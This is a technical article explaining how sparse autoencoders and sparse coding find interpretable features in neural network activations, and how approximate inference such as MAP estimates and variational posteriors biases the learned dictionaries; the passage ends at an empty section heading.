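# Learning interpretable features of neural networks without labels, and how approximate inference biases them

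## Activations, features and what it means to find them without labels

A neural network turns its input into long lists of unlabeled numbers before it produces an output. Interpretability research tries to work out which properties of the input these numbers encode. One branch starts without a list of properties to look for. An algorithm takes a large sample of a network's internal states and breaks each one into a few recurring parts, and a person or another model then names the parts. The best-known such algorithm is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs internal states through a wide hidden layer in which most units are zero. It descends from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s. Finding the parts of even one state is computationally hard, so practical methods solve an approximation of the problem, and the approximation affects which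 parts they learn.

### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the vector has 512 entries. When the model reads "Alice gave Bob a snack", the activation of the token "snack" at the third layer is the 512 numbers in its vector after that layer. These numbers carry information about the word itself and about its context, because the attention layers copy information forward from earlier tokens.

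Reading an activation one entry at a time sometimes works inside a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), where each entry is the output of one neuron, but it often fails because a neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

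There is even less reason to expect individual entries in the residual stream to be meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why using word vectors, which have the same property. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that read the vectors by its inverse, the model's outputs stay exactly the same, but every entry can change. MLP neurons are different because a non-linear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

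### Features as directions

We use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with "properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own", which they admitted was slightly circular. Researchers also often use "feature" for a unit that an algorithm has learned. We call such a unit a latent because it may not match anything the network represents.

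If features do not sit in single entries, they may correspond to directions, meaning fixed patterns across many entries. The classic evidence comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that an activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

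where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The features themselves can be complicated, non-linear functions of the text; only the last step, from features to activation, is linear. One argument for expecting this form is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

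It is unsettled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds, partly because people mean different things by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) cites formal work connecting three of the meanings: a concept occupies a subspace, a linear classifier can detect it, and adding a vector can change it. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) cites work on known exceptions, which are features that a single direction cannot represent.

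### Superposition

A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. Their toy network compressed a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstructed the list, with a ReLU at the output. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With five features, two dimensions and no zeros, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%,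 it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a related experiment, a version without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Three directions in a plane are enough to show the difficulty that superposition creates. Place them 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

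Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, so the activation is $(1,0)$. Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the true strengths. Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1. The projections are ½, ½ and −1, so the same procedure finds the right features but at half their true strength, a distortion called interference.

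A worse problem is that the activation alone doesn't determine the strengths. The three directions sum to zero, so the strengths (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2) all produce exactly the same activation. Choosing between them requires an extra assumption, usually sparsity, which means that few features are present at once. The best explanation is then the one that uses the fewest directions, which is (1, 1, 0) if strengths can't be negative.

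Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even when nothing is in superposition.

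### Probes and dictionaries

A linear probe is the standard labelled method. A researcher picks a concept, collects activations from text with and without it, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights define a direction. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews probes that recover places and dates from activations, and one that separates true statements from false ones across several topics.

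A probe can only find concepts that someone has labelled, and it may succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept in the training examples. Superposition also limits probes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where features add up linearly to make the activation, from linear accessibility, where a linear function can recover them. In the three-direction example, if at most two features are present and strengths are never negative, the activations in which feature 1 exceeds ½ are those outside a wedge with its corner at $\tfrac12 d_1$. The boundary is a bent line, so no linear probe can match it everywhere, even though the features add up linearly.

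Linear recovery can require many more dimensions than non-linear recovery. For a million possible features with 100 present at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two. These estimates leave out unknown constant factors, so they are more useful for comparing growth rates than as thresholds. Superposition is still possible when features must be linearly accessible. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable features can still be exponential in the number of neurons.

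Dictionary learning uses only activations, without labels. It looks for a set of directions, called the dictionary, so that each activation can be rebuilt from a few of them. The list of weights for one activation is its code, and each position in the code is a latent. Because the method needs no labels, it can find things a researcher would not have thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for DNA sequences and for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. However, no particular concept is guaranteed a latent. When a search for one fails, the cause could be the network, the training sample, the constraints on the dictionary or the way the codes were computed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend a well-tuned probe when the target is known in advance. They see a stronger case for a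 sparse autoencoder (SAE) when a reusable vocabulary of latents helps with discovery or serves many questions.

### Inference and learning

Dictionary methods involve two computations. Inference finds the code for one activation while the dictionary stays fixed. Learning finds the dictionary from many activations. Classical sparse coding does both by minimising

$$\sum_n \|x_n - D a_n\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a_n\|_1,$$

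where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, $a_n$ is the code for activation $x_n$, and the second term penalises large codes. The algorithm alternates: it improves the codes with $D$ fixed, then improves $D$ with the codes fixed. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat the two as separate tasks for the purpose of testing, but stress that each depends on the other.

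The dependence matters because learning has no access to the true codes and must use the ones that inference produces. For one activation $x$ with inferred code $a$, a gradient step changes the dictionary $D$ in proportion to $(x - Da)a^\top$. Each direction moves towards $x - Da$, the part of the activation that is not reconstructed from the code, and it moves further when inference assigns its latent a larger value.

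Inference errors can damage a dictionary that starts out correct. In the three-direction example, suppose the dictionary is perfect and features 1 and 2 are both present, but inference activates only latent 1, at ½, the best value it can take on its own. This leaves $(0, \sqrt3/2)$ unexplained, so the update tilts direction 1 towards direction 2. If the two features often occur together and inference keeps making this mistake, the learned direction becomes a blend of both. SAEs are vulnerable to this because they use one trained encoder for every activation instead of searching for each code separately.

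### How researchers score a dictionary

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a code, usually averaged over many activations. L1 is the sum of the entries' absolute sizes; training often penalises L1 because a count has no useful gradient. Fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures reconstruction:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|x_n - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{x}_n$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. A value of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is exact. More active latents make reconstruction easier, so an FVE means little without the L0 at which it was achieved.

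Neither number measures whether the latents match the network's features. Researchers can measure this with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) when they have generated the data themselves and know the true features. O'Neill and colleagues compute the correlation between every true feature and every latent, pair features with latents to make the overall correlation as high as possible, and average the absolute correlations of the pairs. The MCC measures inference when it is computed on codes, and learning when it is computed on dictionary directions. Researchers can't compute the MCC against the true features of a real language model, because they don't know what those features are.

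There, researchers mostly use automated interpretability scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short explanation. A model then uses only that explanation to predict how active the latent will be on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Explanations of individual latents can read equally well but score very differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the first five latents in one of its dictionaries. The explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The choice of test passages also affects the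 result. Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activity because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept when one examines only the passages that activate them most.

### From the first language-model results to 2026

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The SAE latents scored higher on automated interpretability than single entries, random directions, and the directions from principal and independent component analysis, two older ways of decomposing data. This advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAEs did little better than the alternatives. They could not tell whether the SAEs were getting worse or the explanations were getting harder to write, since latents in late layers may be easier to describe by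 their effect on the output.

Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. Some of those were useless: 168 never fired, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Of the rest, many were far more specific than any neuron. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active. A blinded annotator, one of the authors, rated samples from 162 latents and neurons; the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Substituting the SAE's reconstructions for the real activations preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions. (This is a measure of the model's loss, so it is not an FVE.)

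In 2024, researchers applied the method to much larger models. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, Templeton extracted latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, and Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models.

In a 2026 review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe SAEs as a productive method with different kinds of success. They ask separately whether an SAE recovers a known structure, whether its latents have testable meanings, whether those latents play a part in the network's own computation, and whether they help with a task. Results on practical tasks are mixed and depend heavily on the baseline. Good reconstruction does not establish that an SAE has recovered a known structure, because quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations.

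### Why a readable latent may be unused

An SAE trains on activations without information about what later layers do with them, so it can learn a latent for something in the activation that later layers don't use. Lamsiyah and colleagues, following an argument by Makelov and colleagues, give an example with three-number activations. One input produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and another produces (0, 0, 0). The rest of the network adds the second and third numbers and discards the first. A latent that reads the first number separates the two inputs perfectly, and an accurate explanation of it would score highly, but the latent has no effect on the output.

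Editing the activation is a stronger test, but the same example shows how it can mislead. For a latent with direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, copying the first activation's component along that direction into the second activation changes the second to (1, 1, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, which matches the output for the first input, even though the original difference in output came from the third number, which the edit didn't change. The edit moved information from a number that the network ignores into one that can affect the output but was previously inactive.

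Bricken and colleagues had better evidence than readability for the latents they examined closely. Removing the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and the SAE had been trained without any information about such effects. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and could make little sense of its latents, apart from those that responded to a single token. But they relied on their own inspection of a one-layer model, and automated scores do not always show the same contrast. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on randomised networks had, in several settings, aggregate scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real networks. If removing a latent changes nothing, the network may still use that latent, because it can have a second route to the same answer.

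## Sparse coding as a probabilistic model, and what exact inference would take

The sparse coding objective, which adds a penalty on large codes to the reconstruction error, approximates a calculation with a probability model. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, set out the model for small patches of photographs, and it applies to activations in the same way. It treats each activation as

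$$x = Ds + \varepsilon,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, $s$ is the code and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every entry. From here on, $s$ stands for the unknown code and $a$ for the estimate that an algorithm returns.

The model also needs a prior, which gives the probability of each code before anyone has seen the activation. A sparse prior has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so most entries are close to zero and a few are large. Lewicki and Olshausen also assume the entries are independent.

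These assumptions are simplifications for a language model. A passage in French is more likely than most to mention Paris, but the prior treats the two features as independent. The assumption that the noise has no structure is also doubtful, because $\varepsilon$ contains everything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions, including features that no single direction can represent.

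### The posterior over codes

Given an activation and a dictionary, Bayes' rule assigns a probability to every possible code:

$$p(s \mid x, D) = \frac{p(x \mid s, D)\,p(s)}{p(x \mid D)}.$$

This distribution is the posterior. The first factor in the numerator is large for codes that reconstruct the activation well, and the second is large for sparse codes.

The three directions at 120 degrees give a simple example of a posterior. Suppose the activation is $d_1 + d_2$, the noise is negligible and strengths can't be negative. The codes that fit are $(1+t,\ 1+t,\ t)$ for any $t \ge 0$. If the prior density of each strength $s_i$ is $e^{-s_i}$, the posterior density of $t$ is proportional to $e^{-3t}$. The most probable code is therefore (1, 1, 0), but larger values of $t$ remain plausible. The mean of $t$ is ⅓, so the average code is (4/3, 4/3, 1/3). Measuring the activation more precisely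 wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because the activation has two numbers and the code has three.

### The ideal dictionary update

Learning looks for the dictionary that makes the observed activations most probable. Since the codes are unknown, the probability of an activation has to count every code that could have produced it:

$$p(x \mid D) = \int p(x \mid s, D)\,p(s)\,ds.$$

This is the marginal likelihood, and the ideal dictionary maximises its average logarithm over the data. Olshausen (1996) points out in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* that this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution of the data and the model's.

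Differentiating the logarithm with respect to $D$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial D}\log p(x \mid D) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (x - Ds)\,s^\top\, p(s \mid x, D)\,ds.$$

The usual dictionary update is $(x - Ds)s^\top$. The ideal update averages this expression over every possible code $s$, weighting each code by its posterior probability.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to climb the marginal likelihood. The expectation step computes the posterior for every activation under the current dictionary. The maximisation step then picks the dictionary with the lowest expected reconstruction error under those posteriors. With Gaussian noise, this second step has an exact solution:

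$$D_{\text{new}} = \Big(\sum_n x_n\,\mathbb{E}[s_n]^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_n \mathbb{E}[s_n s_n^\top]\Big)^{-1}.$$

No round of EM can lower the marginal likelihood, although the process can stop at a dictionary that is only locally best.

The solution uses two summaries of each posterior: the average code and the average of $s s^\top$. The second summary includes the covariance, which measures how uncertain the code is. If $\mu$ is the average code and $C$ the covariance, the ideal gradient is proportional to

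$$(x - D\mu)\mu^\top - DC.$$

An algorithm that keeps one code per activation has no estimate of $C$, so it loses the second term.

### Why the exact average is out of reach

In a strict form of sparsity, each latent is exactly zero with high probability, so the posterior must cover every possible set of active latents. A dictionary with 16,384 latents, the size Barin-Pacela and colleagues used for the model Gemma-2-2B, allows about $10^{146}$ sets of 50 active latents. The calculation for any one set is easy if the non-zero strengths have a Gaussian prior, but a computer that had checked $10^{18}$ sets a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$.

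Nearly all of these sets explain a given activation badly, so a good approximation could ignore them, but it is hard to know which ones to keep. Even finding the single best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every dictionary and activation.

A smooth prior avoids the discrete choice but leaves an integral over 16,384 dimensions, which Olshausen calls "computationally intractable". Random sampling can estimate it, but every activation would need its own long sampling run at every stage of learning, and the training data can contain billions of activations.

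### Keeping only the most probable code

Olshausen and Field's original method, from 1996, alternates between improving the codes and improving the dictionary. For each image, the quantity to minimise is

$$\|x - Da\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i),$$

where $S$ is a penalty that favours codes with few large entries. They tried several penalties, including $|a_i|$ and $\log(1+a_i^2)$. On natural images, the dictionary came to consist of small, oriented edge-like patterns, similar to those that activate simple cells in the primary visual cortex.

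Olshausen and Field did not originally derive their 1996 sparse coding method from a probability model. Later that year, Olshausen showed that it follows from maximizing the marginal likelihood if one replaces the integral over codes with the largest value of the integrand. The code at this peak is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. He justified the replacement by arguing that the peak dominates the integral when the noise is small.

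The three-direction example shows why this argument is weaker when there are more directions than dimensions. Removing the noise confines the posterior to the line of codes that reproduce the input exactly, but the probability stays spread along that line. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 1997) lists a tendency to break down at low noise as one of the method's drawbacks.

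Dropping the uncertainty makes the dictionary directions grow without limit. Doubling the length of a direction and halving its weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the objective always favours longer directions. Olshausen and Field had to control the lengths with a separate step. In the ideal update, the term $-DC$ limits this growth. Lewicki and Olshausen approximated this term by fitting a Gaussian around the peak of each posterior, which removed the need for the separate step. Point estimates can also bias where the directions point, even when an algorithm fixes their lengths.

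### From the Laplace prior to the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty comes from one particular choice of prior. A Laplace prior gives each entry of the code a density proportional to $e^{-\beta|s_i|}$, where a larger $\beta$ means that large entries are rarer. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Ds\|_2^2 + \beta\|s\|_1 + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and dropping the constant gives the problem that the MAP code solves:

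$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|x - Da\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\beta.$$

This is the sparse coding objective for one activation, with a factor of ½ that only changes the scale of $\lambda$. The formula for $\lambda$ implies that the penalty should be larger when activations are noisier or strong features are rarer. In practice, researchers usually tune $\lambda$ because they know neither the noise level nor how rare strong features are.

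The penalty produces exact zeros because its slope doesn't flatten out near zero. Each unit of activation adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, however small the activation, so a latent stays off unless activating it improves the reconstruction at a faster rate than that. The same slope makes the values of active latents too small, which is called shrinkage. We can infer little about the rest of the posterior from the zeros, because they are a property of its peak. Codes sampled from a Laplace prior almost never contain an exact zero, so this prior only loosely describes features that are usually absent altogether.

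With a Gaussian prior, the penalty would be the sum of squares, and the best code would be a linear function of the activation, with almost every entry non-zero. The Laplace prior makes this function non-linear, even though the model adds up features linearly. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) explain that overlapping directions compete, so a sparse code includes only those needed for a given input. They suggested that this competition might explain mild non-linearities in the responses of simple cells.

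### Algorithms for finding a sparse code

The L1 problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps improving the code can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts with $a = 0$ and repeats two steps:

1. **Gradient step.** Compute $v = a + \eta D^\top(x - Da)$. The expression $x - Da$ is the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained, and multiplying by $D^\top$ measures how well each direction matches it. The step size $\eta$ must be no larger than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$.
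2. **Threshold.** Move every entry of $v$ towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, and set it to zero if it would cross over. If strengths can't be negative, set all negative entries to zero as well.

We return to the activation $d_1 + d_2$, with non-negative strengths and $\lambda = 0.1$. The largest eigenvalue for the three directions is 3/2, so we can use $\eta = 2/3$. The first gradient step gives (⅓, ⅓, −⅔), and the threshold turns this into about (0.27, 0.27, 0). The first two values both rise to 0.44 in the next round and 0.56 in the one after, and eventually settle at 0.8. The third latent stays at zero because its direction points away from the unexplained part of the activation.

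Interference limits a single projection to ½. ISTA corrects this by computing the reconstruction error after each round and raising both values. The remaining error comes from the penalty, which leaves the final strengths in this example at $1 - 2\lambda$, or 0.98 for $\lambda = 0.01$.

ISTA can need many rounds. FISTA, a faster version that Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, applies the same two steps but starts each round slightly ahead of the current code, in the direction of its most recent change. After $t$ rounds, the gap between its objective and the best possible value shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^2$, compared with $1/t$ for ISTA. Each round still multiplies by the dictionary twice, once to reconstruct the activation and once to compare the dictionary directions with the reconstruction error. An SAE encoder does one multiplication of the same size, so 100 rounds take roughly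 200 times as much computation.

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, builds the code one latent at a time. It finds the direction that best matches the activation, gives that latent the full projection as its value, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. This avoids the L1 penalty, but the basic version doesn't correct earlier values when it selects another direction. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show the problem with two directions whose inner product is $\rho$ and whose true strengths are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. If the algorithm starts with the first direction, it gives that latent the value $\alpha_1 + \rho\alpha_2$, which includes part of the second feature. With strengths of 1 and 0.8 and $\rho = 0.5$, the first two values are 1.4 and 0.6. FISTA adjusts both latents together, so it can correct this kind of error and switch off a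 latent it activated too early.

### When a known dictionary determines the code

An algorithm can find the correct code only if the activation and the dictionary determine it. Suppose the dictionary is correct, there is no noise and at most $k$ features are present. If two different codes $s$ and $s'$ produce the same activation, then $D(s - s') = 0$, where $s - s'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. The code is therefore unique if every set of $2k$ or fewer directions is linearly independent. The three-direction dictionary does not meet this condition for $k=2$, because its directions sum to zero. If strengths could be negative, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) would produce the same activation.

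With noise, near-cancellation is also a problem. The restricted isometry property rules it out by requiring that

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|_2^2 \le \|Dv\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta)\|v\|_2^2$$

for every $v$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries and some $\delta$ below 1. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the distance between any two sparse codes. If $\delta$ is small enough, minimising the L1 norm among codes that fit also recovers the true code exactly in the noiseless case. This is a central result of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For $m$ possible features, random directions have the property with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k \ln(m/k)$.

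The estimates by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, come from growth formulas of this kind with the unknown constants set to 1. With a million features and 100 present,

$$k\ln\frac{m}{k} \approx 920, \qquad \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k} = 20{,}000.$$

In simulations with random directions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the constant for non-linear recovery was near 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. This is still below a typical hidden size of 4,096.

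The linear figure is less secure. It comes from a lower bound in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, and the proof requires the tolerated error to exceed $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/m}$. For these values of $m$ and $k$, that threshold is 2.24, although the features lie between −1 and 1. To cover errors of ½ with 100 features present, the proof needs more than 20 million possible features. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the number of dimensions needed grows faster for linear recovery, almost as $k^2$ instead of $k$, but it doesn't prove that 4,096 dimensions are too few for linear recovery of a million features.

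The assumptions behind non-linear recovery are also hard to check in a real network. Nobody knows how many features are present in an activation, and the L0 of an SAE partly reflects how researchers trained it. Testing every set of $2k$ directions is infeasible, even for a learned dictionary. The random-matrix result may not apply either, since there is no reason to expect training to place related features in random directions. If two directions have an inner product of 0.95, an error in the reconstruction can cause an error about 4.5 times as large in the code.

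SAE directions with related meanings do form clusters, which suggests this could be a practical problem. But *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes that small dictionaries blend several features into each latent, so the clusters may reflect the dictionary's size more than the network.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Whether the dictionary is unique is a separate question, because it depends on the data as well as the directions. Without sparsity, the dictionary is not unique, because for any invertible matrix $M$, the dictionary $DM$ with codes $M^{-1}s$ fits exactly as well as $D$ with codes $s$. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because $M^{-1}s$ usually has many non-zero entries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues credit Hillar and Sommer (2015) and Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) with showing that sufficiently sparse and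 varied data can determine the dictionary. The order and scale of its directions remain arbitrary.

A geometric example shows how varied combinations of features help identify the dictionary. Suppose two features are present at a time, in a space with many dimensions. Activations that contain features 1 and 2 fill part of a plane, and activations that contain features 1 and 3 fill part of another. Any other dictionary that also uses two directions per activation must cover the same planes. The two planes meet only along direction 1, so the other dictionary must include that direction. If feature 1 never appeared without feature 2, the data would contain only the first of these planes, and many pairs of directions would describe it equally well.

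Peng and colleagues prove a stronger version of this result. They assume that sparse codes stay distinguishable and that the inputs contain every combination of $K$ features, with enough variation in their strengths. Any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly must then use at least $K$ latents per input, and a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least $2K$. Their example is someone who often sees a tree next to a sidewalk and invents a single word for the two. That person can describe the pair with one word instead of two, but needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk when a tree appears alone.

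No real data set could meet the condition on combinations. With 50 features present out of 16,384, the data would have to include the same $10^{146}$ sets that make exact inference impossible, and many of them would never occur in meaningful text. Peng and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker result about approximate dictionaries too small to hold every feature. Apart from some technical conditions, it requires only that in each pair of features, each sometimes appears without the other. A dictionary of size $m$ then recovers every feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common.

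This weaker guarantee covers few features. If feature frequencies fall as the inverse square of their rank, that number grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, although simulations recovered many more. The result also assumes that training reaches a loss within a constant factor of the best possible one, which is not guaranteed because learning $D$ and the codes together is not a convex problem. The condition on pairs fails for nested features, such as "jazz" and "music", because the specific feature never appears without the general one.

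Peng and colleagues tested consequences of the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. If common features have fixed directions, small dictionaries should contain directions that reappear in larger ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE, and 69% in the Nemotron one, had a match in every larger SAE. Latents that were active more often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

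They also compared SAEs trained on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions matched, versus at most 15% for principal component analysis. The overall similarity of the data sets is therefore unlikely to explain all of the agreement between SAEs.

These results make it harder to argue that SAE directions are arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence that the directions are correct. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. The SAEs also share an architecture and training objective, so they could agree because they make the same mistakes. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed learned different latents.

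## How an approximate posterior changes the features that are learned

Variational inference replaces the exact posterior over codes with the closest distribution from a simpler family, such as Gaussians in which the entries of the code are independent. This affects the dictionary as well as the codes, because learning uses the simpler distribution to update the dictionary. *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models* (Turner, Berkes and Sahani) analyses the resulting bias in small models where the exact answer can also be computed. Turner and Sahani (2011) published a version of the analysis as a book chapter. The argument applies to any model with hidden variables, including sparse coding.

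### The variational bound

Let $q(s)$ be any distribution over the codes of one activation. By Bayes' rule, $\log p(x \mid D)$ equals $\log p(x, s \mid D) - \log p(s \mid x, D)$ for every code $s$. Averaging this over $q$, then adding and subtracting $\log q(s)$, gives

$$\log p(x \mid D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p(x,s \mid D)}{q(s)}\right]}_{F(q,\,D)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid x, D)\big).$$

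The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximate posterior to the exact one. It is never negative, so $F$ is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Computing $F$ doesn't require the exact posterior, so it is a practical substitute for the log-likelihood. Variational learning is expectation-maximisation with a restricted first step. It raises $F$ by improving $q$ within the chosen family, then raises it again by improving $D$.

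The bias follows in four steps:

1. The ideal dictionary maximises the average log-likelihood, whereas variational learning maximises the average log-likelihood minus the average divergence.
2. If the family is too simple to contain the exact posterior, some divergence remains even for the best $q$.
3. The amount that remains depends on the dictionary, because the dictionary determines the shape of the posterior.
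4. The log-likelihood is flat at its peak, so a small move away from the ideal dictionary costs almost nothing in fit. If the move reduces the divergence, the bound rises.

Learning therefore ends at a dictionary that fits the data somewhat worse but has a posterior that is easier to approximate. For a single parameter $\theta$, with average log-likelihood $L$, average divergence $K$ and ideal value $\theta^*$, the shift is approximately

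$$\hat\theta - \theta^* \approx \frac{K'(\theta^*)}{L''(\theta^*) - K''(\theta^*)}.$$

The denominator is negative near a peak, so the estimate shifts in the direction that lowers $K$. Collecting more activations doesn't remove the shift, because $L$ and $K$ are averages that converge to fixed values.

The approximation causes no bias if $K'(\theta^*)$ is zero. This happens when the family contains the exact posterior at the ideal dictionary, because the divergence is then zero and can't fall further. It also happens when the divergence is the same for every dictionary, even if it is large. Turner and colleagues conclude that a good approximation for learning is one whose error varies little with the parameters, which may not be the one with the smallest error.

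### What normalising a point estimate fixes

Keeping only the most probable code is equivalent to using a $q$ that puts all its probability on one point. The divergence from this $q$ to a continuous posterior is infinite, so the method drops that term and maximises $\log p(x, a \mid D)$ alone.

The most visible consequence is that dictionary directions grow without limit. Directions 10 times as long need codes only a tenth as large, which cuts the L1 penalty tenfold. The usual solution is to fix the length of each direction. Turner, Berkes and Sahani call renormalising the weights a "hack" in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*. Fixing the length remains common in SAEs, including ones without an L1 penalty. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which applies SAEs to models that control robots, keeps only the largest entries of each code and gives every decoder column unit length,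 so that an entry measures the strength of its direction.

Fixed lengths don't protect the angles between directions. Gaussian codes make this easy to see because every quantity has a formula. If the entries of the code are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, activations have covariance $\Sigma_D = DD^\top + \sigma^2 I$ under the model. With $S$ for the covariance of the real activations, the average log-likelihood is

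$$-\tfrac12 \ln\det \Sigma_D - \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_D^{-1} S) + \text{constant}.$$

Using the most probable code instead of averaging over codes leaves only the trace term in the objective. Longer directions make the trace smaller, and without the determinant nothing penalizes the extra length. The determinant also affects the angles between directions. For unit-length directions, it is smaller when they overlap, so the likelihood rewards overlap. The point-estimate objective lacks this reward, so the learned directions end up too far apart.

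### Two overlapping directions with a factorised posterior

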